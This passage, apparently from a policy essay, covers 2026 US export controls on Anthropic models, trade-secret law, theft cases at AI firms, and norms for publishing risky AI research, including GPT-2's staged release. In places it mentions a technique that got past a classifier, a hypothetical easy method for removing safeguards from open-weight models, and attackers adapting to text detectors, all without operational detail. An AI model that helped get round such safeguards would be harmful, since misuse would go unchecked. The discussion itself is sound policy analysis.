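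On 26 June Lutnick exempted some users of Mythos 5 from the licence requirement. The exemption covered organisations named in an annex to his letter, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Fable 5 still required a licence, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This suggests that officials cared more about who had the model than about what it could do.

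Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In return, Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards for releasing models. It had also trained a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts harmless programming work more often. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, points out that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement and set no criteria for doing so. The firm represented an Anthropic customer in a lawsuit over the order, so it had reason to emphasise this, but it quotes the reservation directly.

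During these 18 days the Commerce Department restricted access to two models but no papers. Researchers could still read and discuss everything Anthropic had published, and the order's known terms did not stop the company from publishing more. The order affected research mainly through its effect on Anthropic's staff. Rozenshtein warned that controls on weights could shut out some of the researchers the company needed to fix the flaw that worried the government.

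### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

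Mayer Brown noted that the order was much broader than the military intelligence regulation. An accountant in Canada who used Fable 5 to check a spreadsheet needed the same licence as a Russian intelligence officer. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives questioned the interim controls in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked whether the department had completed the interagency review and public notice that the Act requires before officials identify an emerging technology, and whether other models with the same capability remained unrestricted.

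Lawyers also doubted that Anthropic had exported anything. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. Someone who uses Fable 5 types a prompt and gets an answer, without seeing the weights or the code. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access alone does not count as a release. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also said that using cloud software remotely was not an export. The House of Representatives evidently thought the law left a gap, because in January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS power over remote access.

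The government could answer that users can take a model's abilities without seeing its weights. In *distillation*, a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of doing this. Harvard Law Review responds with an analogy to ordinary software. With great effort, people can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules do not treat sharing that version with a foreigner as a deemed export. The analogy is legally reasonable, but if distillation is much easier than reconstructing source code, that would be a good argument for changing the law.

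The government could also argue that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology. Just Security gives the example of a user in a restricted country who gets an American model to write code for a missile guidance system. This argument avoids the problem of release, since the user plainly receives the answer. But it would justify blocking only answers of that kind, not the Canadian accountant's spreadsheet. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also have to argue that the developer's filters cannot separate the two, a point on which it and Anthropic disagreed.

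Weights fit the export rules more easily. Rozenshtein and Harvard Law Review both regard them as the technology itself, so the order's legal basis was probably strongest against foreign employees who worked directly with the weights and weakest against ordinary customers. An unpublished training method is similar, because an engineer who explains it to a foreign colleague has clearly released it. Most of the doubts about the June order would therefore not help a laboratory that received a similar letter about a method. The laboratory could still ask what controlled item the method was for, and what evidence linked it to a foreign intelligence service.

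No court has ruled on this. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) confirmed on 31 July.

### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

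Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump had taken what looked like a milder approach. On 2 June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, which directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The agencies were to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and to design a voluntary framework under which developers would work with the government before releasing such a model. The government could have access to the model for up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models.

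The measuring process is classified, so a company's own engineers may not be allowed to know how the government decides that their model is dangerous. A commentator quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* objected that most laboratory staff have no security clearances. Ordinary classification could not cover the Californian laboratory's method, but it would still affect what the laboratory can learn about its own product.

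Just Security argued that Trump could not have imposed licensing through this order anyway, because he would have needed a new or existing law that gave him the power. Ten days later Lutnick claimed that the Export Control Reform Act was such a law. OpenAI had planned a general release of its new GPT-5.6 model, but on 26 June it limited the model to a small group of partners at the government's request and shared their names with officials. The administration approved a broad launch in July.

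Commentators on both the right and the left concluded that the United States now had licensing in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued this on the day OpenAI limited its release, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* did so after the agencies had reportedly finished the framework in early August. The evidence of compulsion is circumstantial because OpenAI agreed to the request, but the company had seen the government take a competitor's best models off the market two weeks earlier.

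The administration did not publish the framework. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October that the public still did not know which models the framework covers or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. Emil Michael, a senior Defense Department official on Trump's "super intelligence" task force, promised to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*.

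Michael's threat changes the restriction's purpose. The Corson panel's conditions and the born secret rule both depend on what the information is and what an enemy could do with it. If officials impose a control because a company has been uncooperative, two laboratories with the same method could be treated differently. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers suspected this motive in June, because the Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models. Nobody has shown that the dispute caused the June order, and Amazon's report gave officials a separate reason for concern. A published standard would make it easier to tell whether officials imposed a control because of the information or because of the company's conduct.

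In November BIS addressed remote access again, this time for chips, by requiring companies to get a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that rent significant computing power to firms headquartered in China. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as a departure from BIS's earlier advice that providing computing power was not subject to the export rules. However, the requirement concerns physical chips, which BIS has controlled for years, so it leaves open whether a company exports a model by letting a foreigner use it. The same rule deleted entry 4E091, so in December 2026 the control list had no specific entry for model weights. The Commerce Department could still try to send another company a letter like Anthropic's, and such letters are normally private.

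China may be heading in a similar direction. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. If it adopts them, American advocates of openness could no longer count on Chinese developers to keep publishing their models.

### Secrecy without state funding or clearances

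Critics of the defence comparison object that defence secrecy developed around state-funded work. Weapons scientists work in guarded buildings, hold security clearances and knew about the restrictions when they took the job. A frontier developer raises money from investors, sells to the public and hires from all over the world.

The objection fails as a point of law, because the born secret rule applies even to a physicist who has never worked for the government, and export control applies even to a company that has never taken public money. The June order confirmed that officials are willing to use this authority, though they may have exceeded the law when they restricted ordinary users.

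The objection is stronger when it concerns what secrecy requires in practice. Before the government grants a clearance, investigators check the person's debts, foreign contacts and past conduct. Export control depends mostly on nationality and immigration status. If a letter covered the Californian method, the laboratory could explain the method to an American engineer with large gambling debts but would need a licence to explain it to a trusted British colleague. The American would break the law by passing it to a foreign government, but nobody would have checked beforehand whether he was likely to do so. The letter would also do nothing to secure the laboratory's network.

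Aschenbrenner accepted much of this. He expected the government to become deeply involved in building the most advanced systems and the core researchers to move into secure facilities. RAND likewise judged that developers would need help from the national security agencies to reach its highest level of protection. In their view, the government should help supply the missing clearances and guarded buildings.

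Supplying them would be expensive, and the law does not settle who should pay. An inventor under a patent secrecy order can claim compensation, and a defence contractor gets paid for classified work. Anthropic lost the use of its two best models for 18 days, and export control gives a company no comparable right to compensation. The government would also have to get the researchers security clearances or replace them. Many were born abroad, and some could not get a clearance or would not want one. Some might also leave the country and take their knowledge with them. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, warned after the June order that it could persuade Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to go back to China.

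## The case for treating AI research as company property

A company may want to keep a training method secret even if nobody thinks it is dangerous, because the company paid for the work and wants to earn the money back. Defenders of this secrecy argue that private investors fund most frontier research and would fund less of it if competitors could copy the results for free. They add that the law already protects such work, so companies don't need security clearances or officials deciding what they may publish.

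The claim about investment holds only under some conditions. Suppose the Californian laboratory spent $30 million on trial runs to find the method that halves the computing power a model needs, and the method saves it $100 million on its next model. If it publishes, a competitor also saves $100 million and pays nothing for the trials. The laboratory is still $70 million better off than if it had never done the research, so copying alone does not remove its reason to invest. But if the two companies then cut their prices until customers have received the whole saving, the laboratory ends up $30 million poorer and the competitor loses nothing, so the laboratory may wait for somebody else to run the trials next time.

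Model prices suggest that this kind of competition is real. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two studies that found open-weight models cost customers 70–90% less to use than closed models of equal ability. Any company may sell access to an open-weight model, so nobody can charge much more than the cost of running it. Yet the paper also reports that since 2023 the number of developers making open-weight models has grown faster than the number making closed ones. Free copying does the most damage to companies that have little to sell except the model, and some open-weight developers earn their money in other ways. Alibaba, for example, rents out computers on which customers can run its free models.

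### What counts as a trade secret

American companies can sue over stolen secrets in federal court under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. According to CCN's *Elon Musk*, a news site's explainer on a lawsuit by Musk's AI company, the first company to win a verdict under the act sued over a stolen fig jam recipe. The act's test for a trade secret also applies to a recipe for training an AI model, and the European Union's 2016 directive on trade secrets uses nearly the same test.

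The owner must show that the information has economic value because people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily discover it legitimately. The halving method qualifies easily. A list of failed experiments can also qualify, since a competitor who had it could skip them. A method published in a paper cannot qualify, even if few people have read the paper. But a combination of published techniques can be a trade secret if the combination itself is not generally known, which weakens the openness argument.

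The owner must also have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, such as passwords, confidentiality agreements and limits on which employees can see it. These measures need not be perfect, so a laboratory could satisfy a court with precautions that a foreign intelligence service would get past without much trouble.

Finally, somebody must have taken, disclosed or used the information wrongfully, which lawyers call *misappropriation*. Besides theft and broken promises of confidence, this covers bribery, and a company that uses a secret can be liable if it had reason to know that somebody else obtained it in one of these ways. A competitor that has no inside information may lawfully take apart a product it has bought to see how it works. (Courts have yet to settle how far this freedom extends to distillation.)

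### One method, four outcomes

A patent gives an inventor the right to stop others from using an invention, normally until 20 years after the application. In return, the inventor must describe the invention well enough for another skilled person to make and use it. The invention must be new and not obvious, and it cannot be just an abstract mathematical idea. This last condition can make machine learning methods hard to patent, because a new method may amount to a formula and a few lines of code. In September 2025, however, a review panel at the US patent office withdrew an objection of this kind to a Google DeepMind application for a way of teaching a model new tasks without spoiling its performance on old ones.

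The laboratory could therefore publish its method, patent it or keep it secret, and an employee might carry it off whatever the laboratory decided.

If a laboratory publishes a method, every competitor can use it immediately. The laboratory gets the credit, which helps it recruit, and publication prevents anyone else from patenting the method later. However, the laboratory can never again claim the method as a trade secret. In the United States, it still has a year after publishing to apply for a patent, but in most of Europe it is already too late.

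If a laboratory applies for a patent, the patent office normally publishes the application after 18 months. Competitors can then read it, but once the patent is granted they cannot lawfully use the method in that country without permission, even if they discovered it themselves. A Chinese developer could use the method freely in China unless the laboratory also had a Chinese patent. The laboratory would struggle to detect infringement, since competitors train their models inside their own data centres. If the method becomes obsolete in three years, the rest of the patent's 20-year term is also of little use. Google obtained an American patent on the transformer in 2019, but is not known to have sued any of the competitors whose models use it.

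A company can protect a method as a trade secret without filing an application, and the protection can last indefinitely. It ends if a competitor finds the method independently and publishes it. If the competitor also keeps the method secret, both companies can own the same trade secret without knowing it. Or the competitor could patent the method, though American law lets the first company keep using it if it had done so commercially for at least a year beforehand.

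In the last case, one of the laboratory's engineers resigns, takes no files with her, and explains the method from memory to her new employer. American courts generally treat this like copying a document. The Supreme Court of Washington State did so in 1999, in a case about insurance salesmen who had memorised their old firm's client list. But the laboratory would find this much harder to prove than copying, because remembering a method leaves no entry in a computer log.

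### Secrets and skills

Suppose instead that the engineer never describes the method to anyone. Working on it taught her which kinds of shortcut tend to succeed, and she steers her new team towards them. Courts regard general skill and experience as the worker's own, even if she gained them at her employer's expense, so the laboratory has no claim. But she might also propose an experiment she knows will work, or talk a colleague out of one she knows failed. A judge would have trouble deciding whether she had revealed a secret or used her judgement, and she might not be sure herself.

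An employer could avoid the problem with a *non-compete clause*, a promise by the employee not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. California has refused to enforce such clauses against ordinary employees since the nineteenth century, and since 2024 its law has also covered clauses signed in other states. The Defend Trade Secrets Act also bars judges from forbidding someone to take a job, and lets them attach conditions only if there is evidence of threatened misappropriation, beyond the fact that the person knows a great deal.

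Most of the leading American developers have their headquarters in California, where a company can require a researcher who leaves to keep particular secrets, but has to offer her enough to stay if it wants to stop her taking her experience to a competitor. A company that wants to protect its information therefore has to compete for people, much as the talent argument recommends. Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, writes that staff at leading laboratories commonly tell him secrecy doesn't slow the field, because people change employers so quickly that the companies might as well publish.

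English law is more favourable to employers, because courts will enforce a non-compete clause that goes no further than is reasonably necessary to protect an employer's legitimate interest. Business Insider reported in April 2025, citing former employees, that Google DeepMind had used non-competes of up to a year for some of its AI staff in the UK, and had paid some of them while the clauses applied. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that DeepMind staff contacted him every week in despair about their notice periods and non-competes. Google said it used the clauses selectively to protect its legitimate interests.

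If the halving engineer worked in London, her knowledge of the method might be too old to matter after a year of paid leave, but the leave would also keep a scarce expert idle. A country that wants more advanced AI work done has reason to dislike this, even if it suits the company.

### How companies now decide what to publish

OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gives detailed test results but omits the model's size and design, the hardware and computing power used, the training method and how the company assembled the data. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was a more salient reason than safety for the time being, though he expected that to change. According to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases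 as competition heats up*, he also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so widely, because AI would eventually become too powerful to give away.

These two reasons do not justify withholding the same details. The type of chip OpenAI used would help a competitor estimate its costs but would hardly help a criminal. OpenAI gave both reasons for the whole list, so readers could not tell which details it considered dangerous. As Björkegren notes, some observers pointed out that the industry became secretive just as its models became economically useful. That timing does not show that the safety concern was insincere, since a model can become profitable and dangerous at the same time.

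In 2023, Google also began to let its researchers publish a paper only after the company had had a chance to use the findings in its products, Fox Business reported, relying on the Washington Post. The Financial Times reported stricter rules at Google DeepMind in April 2025, based on interviews with seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months. The Financial Times article, excerpted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), adds that researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers under the new rules.

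DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider field. In January 2026, however, its co-founder Demis Hassabis acknowledged to Albergotti that commercial pressure kept companies from sharing some work as openly as before, which he called "a shame on the one hand, but it's understandable". He also thought that the retreat from open research was slowing progress, though laboratory staff had told Albergotti otherwise.

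The embargo may have led some researchers to leave DeepMind. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports figures from Zeki Data, which tracks technical staff through public information. In the second quarter of 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, and by the third quarter of 2026 it hired about two. Zeki suggests that the publication rules weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions, but the evidence for this is thin. Current and former staff also mentioned money, low morale and the chance to own shares in a competitor before it went public. The most common destination was Anthropic, which took 25% of those who left over the previous year. Anthropic is not known for disclosing how it trains its models, so the people who went there presumably had other reasons for leaving as well.

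### Three cases

Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer at Google, began copying confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022. Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026) reports that he took more than 2,000 pages, including chip designs and software that makes thousands of chips work together to train large models. While still at Google, he talked to one Chinese start-up about becoming its chief technology officer, and he later founded his own. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a line about Google's computing platform from a document he circulated in November 2023: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said he had an intern scan his identity card so he would seem to be at the office while he was in China.

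In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Under American law, espionage carries up to 15 years in prison per count, compared with ten for trade secret theft. Both charges concerned the same files, but for espionage prosecutors had to prove that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that in August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved this for the period when Ding copied the files. Ding did not apply to a Chinese government-backed talent programme until later in 2023.

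On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too low. Federal sentencing guidelines for theft depend heavily on the owner's financial loss, and Google still had its files. Ding is appealing. The State Department imposed sanctions on his business network in October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) puts the number of Chinese entities at five. The government thus treated the theft as a foreign policy matter even though the espionage convictions had not survived.

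The dispute between Elon Musk's company xAI and OpenAI shows how hard it is to hold a new employer responsible for secrets its recruits are accused of taking. xAI sued in September 2025, alleging that eight employees had taken source code and other secrets behind its Grok chatbot when they left for OpenAI, according to Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged the thefts or that the employees used stolen secrets in their new jobs. xAI tried again, focusing on what an engineer named Xuechen Li had said while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin dismissed the suit for good on 15 June, holding that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI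 Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

xAI did better at first against Li himself, whom it sued separately. It alleged that he copied secrets from his work laptop on the day he received millions of dollars in company stock, and resigned three days later. Li denies wrongdoing. Lin temporarily barred him from any role in generative AI at OpenAI until xAI confirmed the deletion of any secrets he held, CCN reported. For an engineer who builds language models, that leaves little to do at OpenAI. Evidence of copied files can therefore get an employer something close to a non-compete clause even in California, at least for a while. An engineer who carries everything in her head gives a judge much less reason to intervene.

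Even if xAI's suit against OpenAI had survived, xAI would have had to prove that OpenAI used the secrets. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a commentary by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, suggests that this might have been the harder problem, because an outsider can hardly show that one stolen file influenced a frontier model. If OpenAI had used the halving method, for instance, its training bill would have been lower, but customers would not have noticed any difference.

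The third case began on 30 September 2026, when OpenAI found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, on 9 October. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). A judge ordered him held without bail as a flight risk. According to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, prosecutors said that a member of the Saudi royal family had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project. They left open whether he wanted to help a foreign government, advance his own business prospects or do both.

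Prosecutors later said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations. They said many of these included discussions of possible trade secrets. Alfozan denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia, and his lawyer says he has no special ties to its government. The indictment of 27 October charges him only with intercepting conversations (Tom's Hardware, *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings*). That charge is easier to prove because prosecutors don't have to show that anything he recorded was valuable or secret. In November he was still seeking bail, and prosecutors had said they might add more serious charges.

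### What is profitable and what is dangerous

Property law and national security often protect the same things. The weights of a model that is unusually good at breaking into computers are worth a great deal to their owner and could do great harm in the wrong hands, so a company that guards them for profit also protects the public. But the company will guard them only as well as its own interests require. If a theft would cost it $100 million, it has no commercial reason to spend $500 million to prevent it, even if the theft would do billions of dollars of damage to other people.

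Other results are profitable but harmless, or dangerous but worth little to their owner. A technique that makes a shopping assistant cheaper to run threatens nobody, yet a company may keep it secret for years. Another team at the same company might discover an easy way to remove the safeguards from other developers' open-weight models. No customer would pay for this, and a paper about it would attract attention, so a reviewer who considered only the company's competitive position would let the team publish at once.

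Companies may also hide results to avoid embarrassment. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, summarising the Financial Times, reports researchers' claims that DeepMind held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A person close to DeepMind told the Financial Times that DeepMind did not block papers on security vulnerabilities. Agreements not to disparage a company can also cover criticism that contains no trade secrets. *Google сплашва служителите си, за да не говорят за опасностите*, a Bulgarian summary of a Washington Post report from November 2026, says that many DeepMind employees in London had signed such agreements and felt unable to discuss their concerns about AI in public.

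An owner may also share a secret with anyone it likes. The Californian laboratory could license the halving method to a foreign company under a confidentiality agreement, and the method would still be a trade secret. If the laboratory went bankrupt, its creditors would want the method sold to the highest bidder. To stop either deal, the government would have to use export control or its powers to review foreign investment.

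## The case for deciding what to publish item by item

Suppose again that a team at an AI company discovers an easy way to remove the safeguards from other developers' open-weight models. The company has no commercial reason to keep the method secret, and American export rules generally leave published research alone. Many researchers think the team should still ask whether a paper would do more harm than good before posting it. They want AI research to be open by default, but want researchers and developers to hold back particular results voluntarily, before any law requires it.

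Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, point out that researchers already choose how much to release. Few of them publish a complete working system with every paper, and they promote some results far more than others. Google said in 2019 that it generally shared its research but reviewed the risk of abuse first. A developer can vary what it releases, when and to whom. On this view, a researcher who withholds a dangerous tool can still practise open science by publishing the idea behind it.

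People can agree about the dangers of a release and still disagree about whether to publish it. Some critics of restraint accept that a result is dangerous but expect another group to publish it anyway. Some supporters of restraint admit that a model is fairly harmless but want to withhold it as practice for the dangerous models they expect soon. Whittlestone and Ovadya think researchers would understand one another better if they distinguished between these beliefs. They also warn that restraint can leave control over AI with a few wealthy groups, which might use the risk of misuse as an excuse for secrecy.

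### Who gains more from a paper

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, propose judging a single result by whether publishing it would help people who want to misuse a technology more than it would help people who want to prevent misuse. This test leaves out the other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress and economic growth, so a result that does badly on it might still be worth publishing.

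In the safeguards example, the attackers might be criminals who want a free model to write fraudulent messages. If they would soon find the method themselves, or learn it from other criminals, the paper would help them little. Publication matters most to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it. Who these people are depends on what the team releases. A new idea mostly helps capable programmers, ready-made code helps people who could not have written it, and weights help people who could not pay to train a model. The team might therefore publish its idea but withhold the code.

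For publication to do harm, attackers must also read the paper and be able to use it. Some attackers never look at research papers. Some papers describe only one step of a process that needs expensive equipment or years of practice, though an easy method for removing safeguards needs neither. Defensive research can help attackers too, for example when a paper on detecting machine-written text shows them what to avoid.

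Shevlane and Dafoe reject the popular argument for publishing that another laboratory will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to choose as if the whole field would follow their decision. If ten teams each publish because they expect the other nine to, none of them has considered whether the result should be public.

Defenders benefit from a paper only if they learn something new from it and can act on it. A developer that already knows its safeguards are weak gains little from another demonstration. If the weakness is new to the developer, it still needs staff to work on the problem, and a fix has to exist and reach everyone who runs the model. When a model runs only on the developer's own servers, an engineer can install the fix for every customer at once. But a developer cannot recall open weights from people who have already downloaded them. The fix would protect only its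 future models, and criminals could go on using the old one. A team might therefore be right to publish a weakness in closed models but wrong to publish the same weakness in open ones.

### An example with numbers

An invented example shows how these judgements combine. Suppose that attackers who knew the method would do 100 units of harm, and that defenders who knew it would prevent 80. Without the paper, attackers would learn the method anyway with probability 0.6 and defenders with probability 0.3. Publication adds only the harm and benefit that would not have happened otherwise:

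- Added harm: 100 × (1 − 0.6) = 40
- Added benefit: 80 × (1 − 0.3) = 56

The team should publish, even though attackers could do more with the method than defenders could, because the attackers would probably have found it on their own. If their chance of finding it were only 0.3, publication would add 70 units of harm and still 56 of benefit, so the team should hold the paper back. Publication is the better choice only if that chance is above 0.44. Nobody can estimate it very precisely, and two honest researchers could easily reach estimates on opposite sides of 0.44.

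The benefit is 80 units only if the fix reaches everyone who needs it. If it reaches half of them, the added benefit falls to 28, and publication does more harm than good even at the original 0.6. The team could also tell the affected developers privately and publish a few months later. Defenders would then get most of their benefit immediately, and many of the weaknesses would be gone by the time attackers read the paper.

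The calculation also treats all attackers as one person. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against thinking only about the most capable ones. An intelligence service may well find the method on its own, but a small-time fraudster may not, so the 0.6 has to be an average over everyone who might misuse the result.

### What carries over from software security

Computer security researchers already delay publication in this way. Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the program's maker, waits for a repair (a *patch*), and then publishes the flaw. When OpenAI withheld its full GPT-2 language model in 2019, it called the decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security.

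OpenAI's critics used ideas from the same field to argue for openness. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, to study the threat, and published their code and eventually the full weights. Rowan Zellers, one of the team, argued that malicious people could easily build their own model and that defenders needed to study the attack. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, had at first criticised OpenAI's delay, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one, he said the models did carry dangers and that researchers therefore needed access to them.

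Shevlane and Dafoe reply that these arguments depend on facts about software. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch usually removes the flaw completely, and the company can send it to customers over the internet. Software also has a constant supply of flaws that are fairly easy to find, so an attacker might well find one without reading about it.

Weaknesses in other fields can be harder to fix once they are published. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Biologists had a similar dispute in 2011 and 2012 over papers on bird flu, because people's vulnerability to a virus cannot be patched like software.

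AI misuse often exploits ordinary human habits. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. People rely on voices to recognise each other, and it would be very hard to persuade everyone to stop. A telephone company could try to detect artificial voices, but it might have to monitor private calls, and it would sometimes flag real people. Attackers can also adapt to a detector. When the Grover team removed the fake articles that its detector caught, the detector was worse at recognising the remaining ones until it had trained on many of them.

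Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would. They reason from general features of the two fields rather than counting cases, so their conclusion depends on whether they picked the right features. It also fits some uses of AI better than others. If a model is dangerous mainly because it finds flaws in software, programmers can patch those flaws, and the publication practices of computer security should work reasonably well.

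### The staged release of GPT-2

GPT-2 was the first well-known test of this kind of restraint in AI. The model continues a passage of text in fluent English. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and fill social media with abuse. In February 2019 it described the model publicly but released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). It released a version with 355 million parameters in May and one with 774 million in August. Synced (2019), an AI news site, reported the release of the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 5 November.

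This is *staged release*, which means publishing a system in steps, with time between them to look for misuse. According to Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI used the nine months to study the smaller versions before deciding about the larger ones, and it gave four research institutions access to models it had not yet released to the public. Some of this access was through a secure interface, which let people generate text without receiving the weights. This was an early form of *structured access*, where people use a model under conditions set by its developer. The developer can withdraw such access if something goes wrong, which is not possible once the weights are published.

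Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions of GPT-2. When OpenAI announced the final release, it reported average scores of 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI was more willing to release the full model because its text was only slightly more convincing than the previous version's.

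Other results were less reassuring. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text. In August, OpenAI had said that a detector in real use would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% or higher. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human-written messages, for example, would flag 50,000 in every million.

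OpenAI also watched online forums where people had previously organised disinformation and harassment. It found some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no working code and no clear instance of misuse. Most people who discussed misuse seemed to know little about machine learning. The company admitted that it could not see what the best-resourced groups were doing, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

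By August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had reproduced the model. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, intended to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published theirs before OpenAI released the full model, partly to show that others could do the same. Gokaslan told Shevlane and Dafoe that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw, whereas OpenAI was waiting several months.

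Solaiman and colleagues accepted part of this criticism. They wrote that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy once OpenAI had described the model and released the smaller versions, because a motivated group could build the rest. Other developers had released larger language models by November, but OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

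Some critics doubted the company's motives. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a way to create hype, according to Whittlestone and Ovadya. Oren Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for AI, which had taken part in a staged release of Grover. He told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intention but questioned whether "all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, answered that AI researchers would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them if none existed.

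Criminals may not have found GPT-2 useful, because it still needed a good deal of human supervision to produce convincing messages, so the lack of visible misuse does not show that the delay prevented any. The episode is better evidence of whether staged release is practical. OpenAI collected useful evidence between releases, but each agreement with a partner took extensive negotiation, and the company struggled to find out who else had built the model.

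A staged release can also end early if somebody leaks the weights. In 2022, Stability AI at first offered its image generator, *Stable Diffusion*, only through the company's servers. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days later. Sharing a model with more outside researchers allows more testing but also increases the risk of a leak.

### Attempts to agree on a norm

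The idea of reviewing risky AI research predates OpenAI's use of it. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by Miles Brundage and colleagues at institutions including Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and EFF, urged researchers to explore such reviews. The report also suggested sharing some work only with selected groups and recommended learning from computer security.

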